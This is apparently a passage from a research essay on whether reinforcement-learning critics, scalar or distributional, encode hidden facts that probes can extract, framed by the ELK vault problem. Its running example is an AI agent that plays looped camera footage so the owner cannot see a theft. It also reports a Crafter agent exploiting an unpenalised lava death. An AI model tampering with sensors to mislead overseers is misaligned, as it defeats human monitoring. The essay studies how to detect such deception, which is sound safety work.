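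In MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues compared an agent trained on position goals with one trained on velocity goals. By squared error, the models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. However, the environment can't explain the errors that the two models share. Those errors, and some of the agreement between the models, may come from the training and extraction settings, which were the same for both agents.

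### What a distributional critic adds

Adamczyk and Letcher and colleagues work with expected returns. The extension to return distributions that follows is a new derivation, not a published result, but it needs only one more step. *ADDQ* (2025), a paper on distributional Q-learning, writes the distributional Bellman equation as a sum weighted by transition probabilities. For a fixed policy, it can be simplified to

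η(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s′)

where η(s, a) is the return distribution for action a in state s. The distribution μ(s′) is what remains if the next state is s′: the return distribution from s′, after discounting it and adding the reward for the step. The critic supplies η, and μ follows from the critic's other predictions, the policy and the rewards. Only the weights are unknown.

The loading bay's return distribution has a probability of 0.2 at −1 and 0.4 at each of 6.29 and 7.1. The lobby's returns, once discounted and added to the reward, are 6.29 and 7.1, while a jammed lift gives only −1. The lift must therefore jam one time in five. We could also work this out from a scalar critic, because there are only two possible next states and they have different values.

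With more next states, the distribution can reveal probabilities that the mean cannot. The weights are unique if the distributions μ(s′) are linearly independent, which means that no one of them equals a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights allowed. To see why, suppose that two different sets of weights, P and P′, gave the same η. Subtracting one sum from the other would give

Σ (P(s′ | s, a) − P′(s′ | s, a)) μ(s′) = 0

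with at least some of the differences not zero, and linear independence rules this out. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) cites a similar theorem of Yakowitz and Spragins from 1968 for the harder case where the component distributions are unknown as well as the weights.

Suppose A, B and C always lead to returns of 0, 1 and 2, respectively. A scalar critic trained on that single goal is not enough to determine t, but a distributional critic is.

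| Probabilities of A, B and C | Mean return | Return distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 always |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | 0 (probability 0.25), 1 (0.5), 2 (0.25) |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1 | 0 (0.5), 2 (0.5) |

The probability of a return of 0 is t. The variance is 2t, so a critic that predicted only the mean and variance would be enough here. Letcher and colleagues mention in an appendix the general rule that if a quantity has a different value for each of n outcomes, its first n − 1 moments determine the outcomes' probabilities. They use the rule to explain why several goals can identify a transition kernel. With a distributional critic, it applies directly to the return for a single goal, provided each next state leads to a different, deterministic return.

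Another appendix contains a counterexample that tests how much the distribution helps. Letcher and colleagues proved that a scalar critic with one reward function cannot, in general, make up for the lack of other goals by predicting returns for every policy and every discount factor. In their environment, the agent starts in one state and can move to any of three others, which it can never leave. Each of these gives its own constant reward. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, some of the probability of reaching the state with reward 1 can be split equally between the other two without changing any expected return.

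The counterexample doesn't work against a distributional critic when the three rewards are all different. Each final state then has a distinct, deterministic return, r/(1 − γ), where r is its reward. The agent may spend some time in the starting state first, which spreads out the possible returns, but the moments of the distribution still determine the three probabilities. If two of the rewards are equal, the counterexample works against both kinds of critic, because the two states with equal rewards have the same return distribution and moving probability from one to the other doesn't change the predictions.

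Random rewards would help a distributional critic even more than they help a scalar one. Suppose that every run ends after finitely many steps, γ is a fraction such as 0.9 or 0.99, and each state has its own random reward. Two different sequences of states must differ in the discounted time spent in some state, for the same reason that no two finite sequences of 0s and 1s have the same return when γ is 0.9 or 0.99. They can then have equal returns only if the random rewards satisfy an exact linear equation, which has probability zero, so every sequence of states has its own return. One reward function would then be enough for an exact distributional critic to reveal all the transition probabilities, even in a stochastic environment where a scalar critic needs about as many goals as there are states.

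A real critic would fall far short of this because many of the returns would be too close together to tell apart. The rewards also could not reflect a difference between states that look alike unless something measured that difference, as with the tags for a missing diamond.

### When different transition probabilities give the same distribution

The simplest failure occurs when two next states are return-equivalent. Suppose the agent hands control of the vault to a contractor, who starts one of two return-equivalent plans, GUARD or FAULTY LOOP. The critic's prediction for hiring the contractor is the same whether the contractor always posts a guard, always lets the thief in, or sometimes does each. Kastner and colleagues group models by their return distributions because a planner doesn't need any finer distinction, but the vault's owner needs to know whether the contractor will let the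 thief in.

The inversion can also fail when all the next states have different return distributions. Suppose state A always leads to a return of 0, state B always leads to a return of 2, and state C leads to either one with equal probability. If the critic predicts 0 or 2 with equal probability for some action, the action may always lead to C, or it may lead to A or B with equal probability. The predicted distribution is the same whether the return is settled as soon as the agent acts or left to chance later.

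As with beliefs about hidden facts, K possible returns can distinguish at most K next states. With only two possible returns, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, a distributional critic reveals no more than a scalar one, because the mean already gives the probability of success. This is true of the vault if none of the plans costs anything. Expenses, discounting, or rewards for intermediate steps can make more returns possible.

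The approximations in a trained critic also matter, but they matter less for a C51-style critic than one might expect. Projecting returns onto a grid preserves weighted sums, so for a fixed policy, the critic that training converges to satisfies the mixture equation exactly, as long as the analyst projects each μ(s′) onto the same grid. But the projection can make linearly independent return distributions dependent. On C51's original grid, certain returns of 0.95, 0.975 and 1 all become mixtures of the atoms at 0.8 and 1.2, so an analyst could not separate three next states with those returns. The quantiles that QR-DQN learns do not combine as weighted sums, so an analyst would have to search for the transition probabilities that best reproduce them, and the best fit might not be the true one.

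### Recovering dynamics from an agent's choices

Sometimes an agent's choices are enough to recover the environment's dynamics, without any values. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved this in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can pursue a wide range of multi-step goals. To estimate the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, they have the agent choose between two goals, one that s′ follows at most k times in n attempts and one that it follows more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one goal. A capable agent chooses the goal that is more likely to succeed, so the value of k at which its choice changes is close to n times the probability.

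If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, this is 0.1. The estimate improves as the agent gets better at longer goals, but an agent can meet the standard without learning about very rare transitions. Choices between goals that must be achieved on the next step reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds that where an agent is not competent at the relevant goals, a wrong model can fit its behaviour as well as the correct one.

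How much an agent's choices reveal also depends on which variables the rewards can depend on. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, supposes that an analyst knows the optimal actions for every reward function of a certain kind. If the rewards depend only on the current state and action, many transition kernels lead to the same optimal actions. For example, in an environment with two states and two actions in each, a kernel has four adjustable probabilities. If none of them is 0 or 1, two can vary without changing any optimal action, as long as the other two change to match. If the rewards can also depend on the next state, the optimal actions determine the transition probabilities in every state where the agent has a choice.

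Richens and colleagues suggest that extracting a model in this way could help when an agent knows more about its environment than its supervisors do, and they cite Christiano and colleagues' report on ELK. They also point out that their proof covers only agents that observe the full state and doesn't establish what an agent knows in any deeper sense.

### States that nobody has named

To invert a critic with any of these methods, the analyst must know the rewards, the discount factor and the policy, which a developer usually would. The critic's predictions must also be accurate, or at least consistent with each other, in the states that matter. States in which someone has tampered with a sensor may be rare in training, so the critic's predictions could be least accurate in those states, where the owner most needs them.

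Of P-learning's requirements, the most serious problem for ELK is that the analyst needs a list of the states. M has a column for each state, and the analyst has to be able to evaluate the critic there. Letcher and colleagues say that their work does not cover partially observed environments. The vault is one of these, since the critic receives camera footage and a record of past actions but not the diamond's position.

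An analyst could treat each history of footage and actions as a state. A completely successful inversion would then give the probability of each possible next camera image. The analyst would still have only a predictor of footage, which is the starting point of Christiano and colleagues' problem.

Adding "real diamond" and "glass copy" to the list of states wouldn't solve this. The critic accepts only footage and actions as input, so the analyst can't get its prediction for either state. Even with those predictions, extra goals wouldn't help if all their rewards depended on what the camera showed, because two states that produce the same pictures now and in the future have identical columns in M for every such goal.

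Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that can't observe the full state. The result implies that a sufficiently capable agent encodes the transition probabilities of states it can't see. But the proof requires the agent to do well at goals about the true states, such as "the diamond is on the pedestal", judged by where the diamond really is. An owner who could check performance on such goals would already have a way to tell whether the diamond was safe. If the goals refer only to observations, Cifuentes notes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

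Some methods infer hidden states from observations instead of starting with a list of them. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this can recover the states, but only up to an orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation of the coordinates. One recovered coordinate might combine the position of the diamond with the status of the camera, and someone would still have to work out which combination of coordinates meant "the diamond is in the vault". The proof also assumes that different states never produce the same observation, but PERFECT LOOP makes an empty pedestal look exactly like one with a diamond on it.

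## What the critic's network may know beyond its output

A fact that doesn't affect returns can't show up in an accurate return prediction, but the network that makes the prediction might still represent it. For example, the critic receives different inputs for GUARD and FAULTY LOOP. It may predict the return of GUARD by estimating how often a thief gets past a guard, and the return of FAULTY LOOP by estimating how often the playback fails. Both calculations produce the same return distribution, but someone who examined the network's intermediate layers might be able to tell them apart.

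Training encourages this only indirectly. It adjusts all the layers to make the output match the returns, so it favours features that help with that and neither encourages nor discourages others. A network could also give both plans the same internal representation early on and lose the difference between them.

A critic's last hidden layer has room for information that doesn't affect its predictions. A C51-style critic, for example, might have 512 units in that layer. Each of the 51 atoms gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the units' activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the prediction for one action depends on at most 50 independent combinations of the activations. The activations can therefore vary in at least 462 other directions without changing that prediction. For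 a scalar critic, which outputs one weighted sum per action, there are 511 such directions.

Once training is over, the activations in the hidden layers depend only on the input, so they cannot reveal a fact that the input contains no trace of.

| Fact | Does the input contain evidence of it? | Does it affect the return distribution? | Where the owner might find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose GUARD, not SEALED BOX | Yes | Yes | A distributional critic's output, or the hidden layers |
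| The agent chose FAULTY LOOP, not GUARD | Yes | No | The hidden layers only |
| Tonight's guard has taken a bribe without leaving any sign | No | Yes | Nowhere, since the critic can only reflect how often guards take bribes |
| Someone swapped the diamond for a perfect copy before the footage began | No | No | Nowhere |

The owner can also read the list of actions, but may not understand what every actuator does. A network that had learned this would be worth examining.

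### Testing a critic with edited states

An analyst can learn something about a critic's knowledge by changing the network's input and watching its output, without examining its internals. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, October 2026) applies this method to an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and tries to mine a diamond. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and it gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health it gains or loses. Its critic is scalar, has no memory of earlier steps, and was trained for 10 billion steps on rewards alone.

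The researchers took states from recorded games, changed one or two things in each, and checked whether the critic's predictions followed the order that the game's rules imply. For example, they took 3,483 states from just before the agent mined its first diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. They made four versions of each state, with both the diamond and the pickaxe, only the diamond, only the pickaxe, or neither. The version with both should have the highest value, because it is the only one in which the agent can collect the reward.

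| What the critic should have learned | Expected ordering | Cases | Correct | Correct if the order were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe | Highest value with both present | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe | Highest value with both present | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| The agent can eat a plant only when it is ripe | Ripe plant above unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
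| Water matters most to a thirsty agent in poor health | Visible water adds most value in that condition | 9,473 | 82.25% | 23% |
| A fuller inventory means that less reward is left | Late-game inventory lowers the value of both early and late scenes | 10,000 | 89.06% | 25% |

The critic's predictions clearly depend on these facts. But the diamond result is not strong evidence of a rule, because a critic that added one bonus for a diamond and another for a pickaxe would produce the same result. The inventory result makes that explanation less likely. Extra items usually lower the prediction, so the pickaxe seems to be worth more when there is a diamond to mine. A sharper test would measure whether the pickaxe raises the prediction more with the diamond in view than without it.

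The critic probably relies on the inventory because each achievement is rewarded only once. It has no memory of which achievements the agent has completed, but its input includes what the agent is carrying. This shortcut can hide other knowledge. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, but the critic typically gives a scene with stone a lower value with the pickaxe than without it. The method therefore can't show whether the critic has learned this requirement.

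The predictions also helped expose a flaw in the rewards. The agent ended 69% of games by walking into lava, which carried no penalty, whereas starving carried a penalty of 0.1 for each point of health lost. In 71.84% of cases, the critic's prediction was negative just before the agent entered the lava. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped ending games by walking into lava and mined diamonds more often.

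All these results come from one training run, and the diamond, iron and plant tests used only states from just before the agent succeeded. To remove a diamond, the researchers replaced it with stone, which the agent can also mine, so the edit changed slightly more than they intended.

A more basic limit is that every fact in the table affects the expected return. Suppose the game also had fake diamonds that gave the same reward as real ones. An accurate critic would value both equally, whether or not its network distinguished them. Similarly, replacing the vault's diamond with old footage of it need not change the prediction, and an unchanged prediction would not show that the network had failed to distinguish the two. Changing the plan from GUARD to PERFECT LOOP would raise the predicted mean from 0.9 to 1, but the increase would reveal only that the camera is now certain to show a diamond.

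A distributional critic would respond to some edits that a scalar critic misses, such as changing GUARD to SEALED BOX. Naderi and colleagues suspect that a single number is too restrictive and suggest representing value as a structured vector. But the analyst has to look at the hidden layers for facts that leave the whole return distribution unchanged.

### Does distributional training produce richer features?

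Since a distributional critic must predict more about returns, its hidden layers may have to distinguish more situations. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) gives the example of a banana and a lemon that have the same expected reward but different reward distributions. A scalar critic can treat both as "yellow", while a distributional critic has to distinguish them from the start because it predicts a different distribution for each. If the agent then learns to make banana smoothies and bananas become more valuable, the scalar critic may wrongly raise its prediction for lemons too.

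In the supplement to their study of dopamine neurons, Dabney and colleagues tested this idea by training networks to predict the reward that followed a photograph of a dog or a bird. Dogs led to a reward of −1 or 3 with equal probability and birds always led to 1, so the mean was 1 for both. Only distributional training produced features that separated dogs from birds. After 1,000 episodes, the researchers changed the reward for dogs to a guaranteed 3, and the distributional network learned the new value much faster than the non-distributional one. When they also replaced the animals with aeroplanes and ships at that point, this advantage shrank greatly, which suggests that it had come from features for recognising the animals.

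The experiment shows that the effect is real, at least in a task built to produce it. But the effect should disappear when the return distributions are the same. If birds had also led to −1 or 3, neither kind of training would have pushed the network to separate them. The same limit applies to the return-based features of Liu and colleagues.

It is harder to say how much this matters in ordinary training. C51 outscored earlier Atari agents, and Dabney and colleagues found that QR-DQN did better still, but these gains could have other causes. Bellemare and colleagues suggested that the many predictions in a distribution might act as extra training tasks for the network. Similarly, *The Value-Improvement Path* (2020) interprets some forms of distributional learning as splitting the problem of representing values into simpler parts.

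Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause by giving a scalar learner and a distributional learner the same experience. When both store their predictions in a table, the mean of the predicted distribution equals the scalar prediction after every update. Suppose each update moves a prediction a tenth of the way towards its target. The new distribution is then 90% old distribution and 10% target, so its mean is 90% old mean and 10% target mean, which is the scalar update. Projection onto a grid doesn't change this if the grid covers every possible return. An agent that chooses actions by their predicted mean returns will therefore behave identically with either critic.

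Lyle and colleagues proved that the same can hold for linear critics, which compute weighted sums of fixed features, if the distributional critic learns the probability of a return at or below each atom. With some other updates, the two critics diverge, but the distributional critic isn't always better. In experiments on two simple control tasks with fixed features, the scalar critic learned faster. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (Bellemare, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) also gives evidence that, with linear critics, a distributional method can do worse than predicting the value directly.

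When Lyle and colleagues replaced the fixed features with a small network that learned its own, C51 generally did better than the scalar learner. They attribute this to better learning in the network's earlier layers and to the softmax. This fits the idea that distributional critics learn richer features, which could help only when the critic learns its own features.

But C51 differs from a standard scalar critic in its loss function as well as in what it predicts. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) separated the two by training critics with HL-Gauss, which shares C51's cross-entropy loss but learns only from a smoothed mean. HL-Gauss outscored C51 across 60 Atari games. A critic that kept the softmax but used squared error did no better than an ordinary scalar critic, so most of the benefit seems to come from the loss.

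They also compared the features directly by freezing each trained network up to its last hidden layer and training a new linear critic on top to play the game from scratch. Features from networks trained with cross-entropy worked better than those from networks trained with squared error, and HL-Gauss gave the best features. The loss alone can therefore produce useful features, without any distribution of returns. However, the test measured how well the features support learning to play, so it could miss facts that are irrelevant to the score.

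Part of the advantage seems to come from coping with noise and changing targets. When Farebrother and colleagues removed a random element from the games' controls, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well, and both beat C51. When the critic only had to evaluate the fixed policy that had collected the data, most of HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error disappeared.

More recent results are mixed. Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026), in *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, studied critics that start from a random number and refine it into a prediction over several steps. Many researchers had assumed that these critics do well because they can represent whole distributions. Agrawalla and colleagues kept the network the same and changed only the target, from the mean return at the next state to the distribution of returns. Success fell from 52% to 30% on one maze task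 and from 86% to 74% on another, and stayed at 72% and 94% on two further tasks. The variance of the critic's predictions rose on all four tasks, in one case from 0.2 to 4.5. The distributional version had apparently learned more about how returns vary, but the agent did no better. Agrawalla and colleagues attribute the success of these critics to the step-by-step refinement instead.

*FLAG* (2026), by contrast, reports that replacing a distributional critic with a scalar one lowered the average score from 0.680 to 0.576 in a task with a simulated running dog. With only five runs of each version, though, the confidence intervals overlap.

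An agent's score is therefore a poor guide to what its critic has learned about the world. Researchers can test this more directly by trying to read facts about the world from the critic's hidden layers.

### Reading the state from the hidden layers

No published study appears to have tested how accurately specific facts about the state can be decoded from scalar and distributional critics that are otherwise alike. The closest comparison is another experiment in Dabney and colleagues' supplement, in which two agents played the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. One had a scalar critic and the other a distributional critic, and both networks had the same hidden layers. The researchers recorded the 512 activations of each final hidden layer during play and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the screen image from them. They use the comparison to illustrate their idea that distributional training produces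 richer representations.

The picture was also the networks' input, so the experiment measured how much of it survived to the last layer, not whether the networks had inferred anything hidden. The average error over all the pixels is also a poor guide to particular facts, because a reconstruction can be right almost everywhere and still leave out a ghost. Each agent produced its own games, so the two decoders worked on different pictures.

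A better test would be to train critics of the same design on the same stored games, one with squared error, one with HL-Gauss and one with C51's distributional targets. Decoders would then be trained to recover the same facts from each critic. If C51 did better than HL-Gauss, the cause would probably be the distribution rather than the loss. Atari games would suit this test well because the machine's memory contains the true state in only 1,024 bits. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) provides trained agents of several kinds and uses this memory to analyse them. But Rainbow, the agent with C51's outputs, differs from the others in more than its critic, so comparing these agents would not isolate the effect of the distribution.

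A network trained on rewards may leave out much of the state, whatever kind of critic it has. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) decoded facts about the game less successfully from agents trained with PPO than from features from other methods, though it describes these results as preliminary.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studies the problem in tasks where the true state is always known. In one family of tasks, the digits of a binary number arrive one at a time. The agent chooses about half of them, and the others are random. It receives a reward of 1 if the final number is divisible by, say, 3. To play well, it must track the remainder so far, which it never sees but could calculate from the digits.

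A network of the same kind tracked the remainders perfectly when trained directly on the correct ones, so it was capable of the task. Trained on rewards alone, one version of PPO achieved 96% of the best possible score for divisibility by 3. A linear decoder then identified the remainder 34 percentage points more often than always guessing the most common one would, where the maximum possible gain was about 60 points. For divisibility by 11, training on rewards recovered only about a third as much information about the remainder as training that included the correct remainders.

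Allchin had the most trouble with tasks where no input leads from two different states to the same next state, so an agent that has lost track of the state never recovers it by luck. The decoder failed to recover the state in 86 of 103 such tasks. In most of these failures the agent also earned little reward, though in rare cases it earned high reward.

Training the network to predict observations helped the decoder. In the version with divisibility by 5, Allchin added a signal that revealed the current remainder a tenth of the time and was otherwise random. Without any useful signal, the decoder beat always guessing the most common answer by 14 percentage points. The signal alone raised this to 38 points, and training the network to predict the signal raised it to 47, while the agent's score rose only from 90% to 93% of the maximum.

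These decoders read the features that the agent used to choose actions, not a critic's features. Still, the networks often failed to encode hidden state that mattered for the reward in these tasks. We have less reason to expect a critic trained only on returns to encode a fact that doesn't affect them.

### Knowledge from pretraining

Many recent critics start from pretrained models. The critic in π∗0.6, a system for folding laundry and making espresso, is built on a vision-language model, and critics for training language models usually start from a language model. Much of what such a network encodes therefore comes from text and images rather than from returns.

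*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* explains that training a language model from scratch with rewards would be almost impossible, because rewards carry so little information. Predicting the next word in a large body of text forces the network to distinguish many concepts, and reward training can then build on them.

Suppose the vault's playback repeats an hour of footage, so a clock on the wall jumps from three back to two. The camera still shows a diamond, so the clock has no effect on the return. A critic trained only on returns would not need to represent the jump. A pretrained network might represent the clock, the fact that clocks don't run backwards, and perhaps even the fact that a repeated hour suggests a recording.

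Training on returns doesn't protect this knowledge. If the clock never helps to predict a return, later updates may overwrite the features that represent it or may leave them intact. Designers who wanted to keep such features could freeze part of the network or continue training the network to predict images as well as returns.

Pretraining also makes it harder to tell what the critic itself has contributed. An analyst who can decode tampering from the critic's activations should try the same decoder on the original model, before any training on returns. If it works equally well there, the owner could have used the original model without a critic. The critic's own contribution would be what it learned from this particular vault, such as what an obscure actuator does or how often the playback fails. Because the pretrained layers start out the same whether the designers attach a scalar or a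 distributional output, the choice of output may matter less for these critics than for critics trained from scratch.

Even a network that has learned a great deal is limited by its input. If the clock ran correctly and the copy of the diamond were perfect, the critic could not determine whether a swap had happened, though pretraining might help it estimate how likely one was.

### Probes, reporters and labels

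The usual way to read a fact from a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input. For the vault, the owner would record the critic's activations h on many nights when the diamond's fate was known, and then fit a formula such as

P(the diamond is safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to match the known answers. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used probes of this kind on an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. It trained them to read one square of the board at a time, so that they would work on boards of any size. A reporter would take the same activations but answer many questions instead of one.

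High accuracy alone does not show that a probe has found anything. If the diamond is safe on 90% of nights, a probe can be right 90% of the time by always answering yes. Allchin therefore measures the share of the remaining gap that the probe closes:

recovery = (accuracy − accuracy of the commonest answer) / (1 − accuracy of the commonest answer)

At 95% accuracy, the vault's probe would have a recovery of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Allchin also trains probes on control tasks to check that the probes are not simply learning the answers themselves, and edits the activations along the direction a probe found to see whether the agent's choice of action changes as it should.

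The same kind of edit could show whether a critic uses what a probe has found. Suppose a probe finds a direction for "the playback is running". If the analyst shifts the FAULTY LOOP activations as if the playback had stopped, the predicted return should drop towards 0, because the camera would show an empty pedestal. So a fact can influence the critic's calculation even though FAULTY LOOP and GUARD get the same prediction. For a perfect glass copy, no such edit should change the prediction, so the analyst couldn't tell whether the network used the fact or merely encoded it.

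One way to find a direction without known answers is contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method originally for language models. It looks for a direction whose readings for a statement and its negation are opposite. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues adapted CCS to agents that play Pong against each other in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*. One player's gain is the other's loss, so they searched for a direction whose reading changed sign when they showed the network the same moment from the opponent's side.

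Contrast-consistent search (CCS) found value-like directions in the late layers of the critic. In earlier layers and in the network that chooses actions, it found which side the ball was on or which side it was approaching. These features also reverse when the players swap sides, so they meet the condition CCS searches for. Probes trained on the critic's outputs could find the value in the action network where CCS could not. The project was exploratory and did not measure the accuracy of its probes. But the difficulty is general, because "the diamond is safe" and "the camera will show a diamond" also both reverse under negation.

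Training with known answers has a similar problem, which Christiano and colleagues raised for reporters. If people can label only the nights they understand, a direct translator and a human simulator both match every label.

A small example shows how a probe on a critic might settle on the wrong one. Let d be 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if the camera will show a diamond in the morning and 0 otherwise. The critic needs c to predict the return, so suppose its activations contain c strongly, as 3c, and d only weakly, as d itself. The probe computes

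score = w₁ × 3c + w₂ × d

and reports that the diamond is safe if the score is above 0.5. On every labelled night, c and d are equal, so any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 match the labels perfectly. Training methods commonly prefer small weights, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. On a night when the playback hides a theft, c is 1 and d is 0. The score is 0.9, and the probe reports that the diamond is safe. The activations contained the right answer, but the labels gave the probe no reason to use it.

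The owner could fix this example by staging some thefts with the playback running and labelling them correctly. On those nights c is 1 and the right answer is 0, so the weights would have to be w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. But staged thefts cover only tampering that the owner has thought of and can check. Labels from an inspector have the same weakness as an inspector's tags, because a probe could learn to predict the inspector's verdict instead of the truth.

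Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers only training based on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out an honest probe, which reads activations. A simple probe on a critic trained from scratch may have an advantage over the reporters that Christiano and colleagues worried about, because it can do little more than read out what the network already encodes, and a network that has only predicted returns is unlikely to contain a detailed model of human reasoning. The network would still contain a strong signal for what the camera will show, and a probe could use that signal to predict human judgements almost as well as it could use a model of human reasoning. A critic built on a language model is more likely to encode that a theft has taken place, but also what people would believe about it.

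## Predicting visited states and several signals instead of one return

Designers can train a critic to output more information instead of searching its hidden layers for facts that its output leaves out. The critic can predict several kinds of reward together, or how much time the agent will spend in each state, either on average or as a full probability distribution. Researchers developed these predictions mainly so that agents could handle new rewards without retraining, but the predictions also preserve information that a single return loses.

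### Two signals at once

Suppose the vault has a scale under the pedestal as well as a camera. In the morning, the camera signal is 1 if the picture shows a diamond, and the scale signal is 1 if the scale registers the right weight. Each signal is otherwise 0. We can compare GUARD with a new plan, PATCHY LOOP, in which a thief takes the diamond on one night in ten while the agent plays old footage. On another one night in ten, the camera breaks and shows an empty pedestal although the diamond is still there.

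| Camera signal, scale signal | Probability under GUARD | Probability under PATCHY LOOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Each signal is 1 with probability 0.9 under both plans, so a separate distributional critic for each signal would make the same prediction for both plans. A critic that predicts the joint distribution would show that the instruments sometimes disagree under PATCHY LOOP. The owner still wouldn't know which instrument was wrong, but would have a reason to check them.

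Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, trained a joint critic on small mazes in which an agent moved at random. In one maze, an agent that reached the reward on one side could no longer reach the reward on the other. In another, it got both rewards or neither. After training on 1.25 million frames, with 84 × 84 pixel images as input, the critic predicted pairs of returns that closely matched those from real runs.

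Zhang and colleagues also split the rewards in six Atari games by source, such as eating beans and killing monsters in Ms. Pac-Man. In several of the games, the joint critic did not outscore an agent that predicted only the distribution of the total. They suspect that success in these games may not depend on how the rewards vary together. If so, the scores are weak evidence of how much the joint critic had learned.

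A joint distribution also gives the return distribution for any weighted sum of the signals, as Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) explain in *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. This solves the problem of the delivery robot's reward doubling at the mailroom. A critic with separate signals for the lift and the mailroom would have predicted the pair (−1, 8.1) instead of the total, 7.1, so the new return could be computed as −1 + 2 × 8.1 = 15.2.

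The signals can be the same reward under different discount factors, which is the kind of information that revealed the timing of rewards in the mouse experiments. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) covers this case with a method whose exact updates provably converge.

Projection onto a grid preserves weighted sums for a single return, but not always for several signals. Wiltzer and colleagues give an example with two signals where it fails. They restore the property by letting some atoms have negative weights, as long as all the weights sum to 1. The critic's output is then not strictly a probability distribution, but they show that converting it into one adds only a limited error.

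### Expected visits to each state

A critic could also predict where the agent will go. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, gives the expected share of discounted time that the agent will spend in each state x after starting in s:

Ψ(x | s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = x | S₀ = s)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to 1. Suppose the diamond starts on its pedestal, a thief takes it with probability 0.1 at each step, and it never comes back. With γ = 0.9, the expected share of time with the diamond in place is 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.53.

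If each state x has a fixed reward r(x), the expected return is

V(s) = Σₓ Ψ(x | s) r(x) / (1 − γ)

The successor representation therefore works for any such reward function, including one devised after training. If the owner later decides to penalise every step on which the diamond is missing, the new expected return can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. But the formula gives only the mean return, and only for the policy that the agent followed.

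A table with an entry for every pair of states is practical only for small problems. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the extension to continuous states, the successor measure, which gives the expected time spent in a region instead of a single state. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) and *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) use networks that turn random noise into samples of future states. Two samples from such a model may come from different runs, so they don't show which states occur in the same run.

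Learning about every state without regard to rewards can also waste effort. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that learns successor measures to tasks with several competing objectives, such as a robot's speed and energy use. The method can in principle find a good policy for any weighting of the objectives, but the unmodified version did poorly, probably because its exploration did not favour the states that mattered. It outperformed earlier methods once Chen and colleagues directed exploration towards the known objectives and also trained it on the observed rewards. A model of the vault could similarly learn too little about the rare states in which someone has tampered with a sensor.

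### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues, who had argued that an agent's values cannot in general reveal the future it expects, record that future during training instead. Their belief map H(s, a) lists how often the agent expects to visit each combination of state and action after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The agent learns it alongside its ordinary Q-values:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

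H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1ₛₐ + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

Here a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′, and 1ₛₐ is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The two rules are the same except that one adds up rewards and the other adds up visits.

If both tables start at zero and each state and action has a fixed reward, then multiplying every entry of H(s, a) by its reward and summing gives exactly Q(s, a), even partway through training. This follows by induction. The equation holds at the start because both sides are zero. If it holds before an update, then weighting the terms in the second rule by their rewards turns 1ₛₐ into r and γH(s′, a\*) into γQ(s′, a\*). The result is the first rule, so the equation still holds after the update.

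Yau and colleagues tested this by training an agent on 500,000 games of a simplified form of blackjack. They added separate states for going bust, winning, tying and losing, so that the reward depended only on the state. When the agent held 10 and the dealer showed 7, the map for taking another card showed that the agent expected to keep drawing until it had a high total. The map peaked at 20 because so many cards count as 10.

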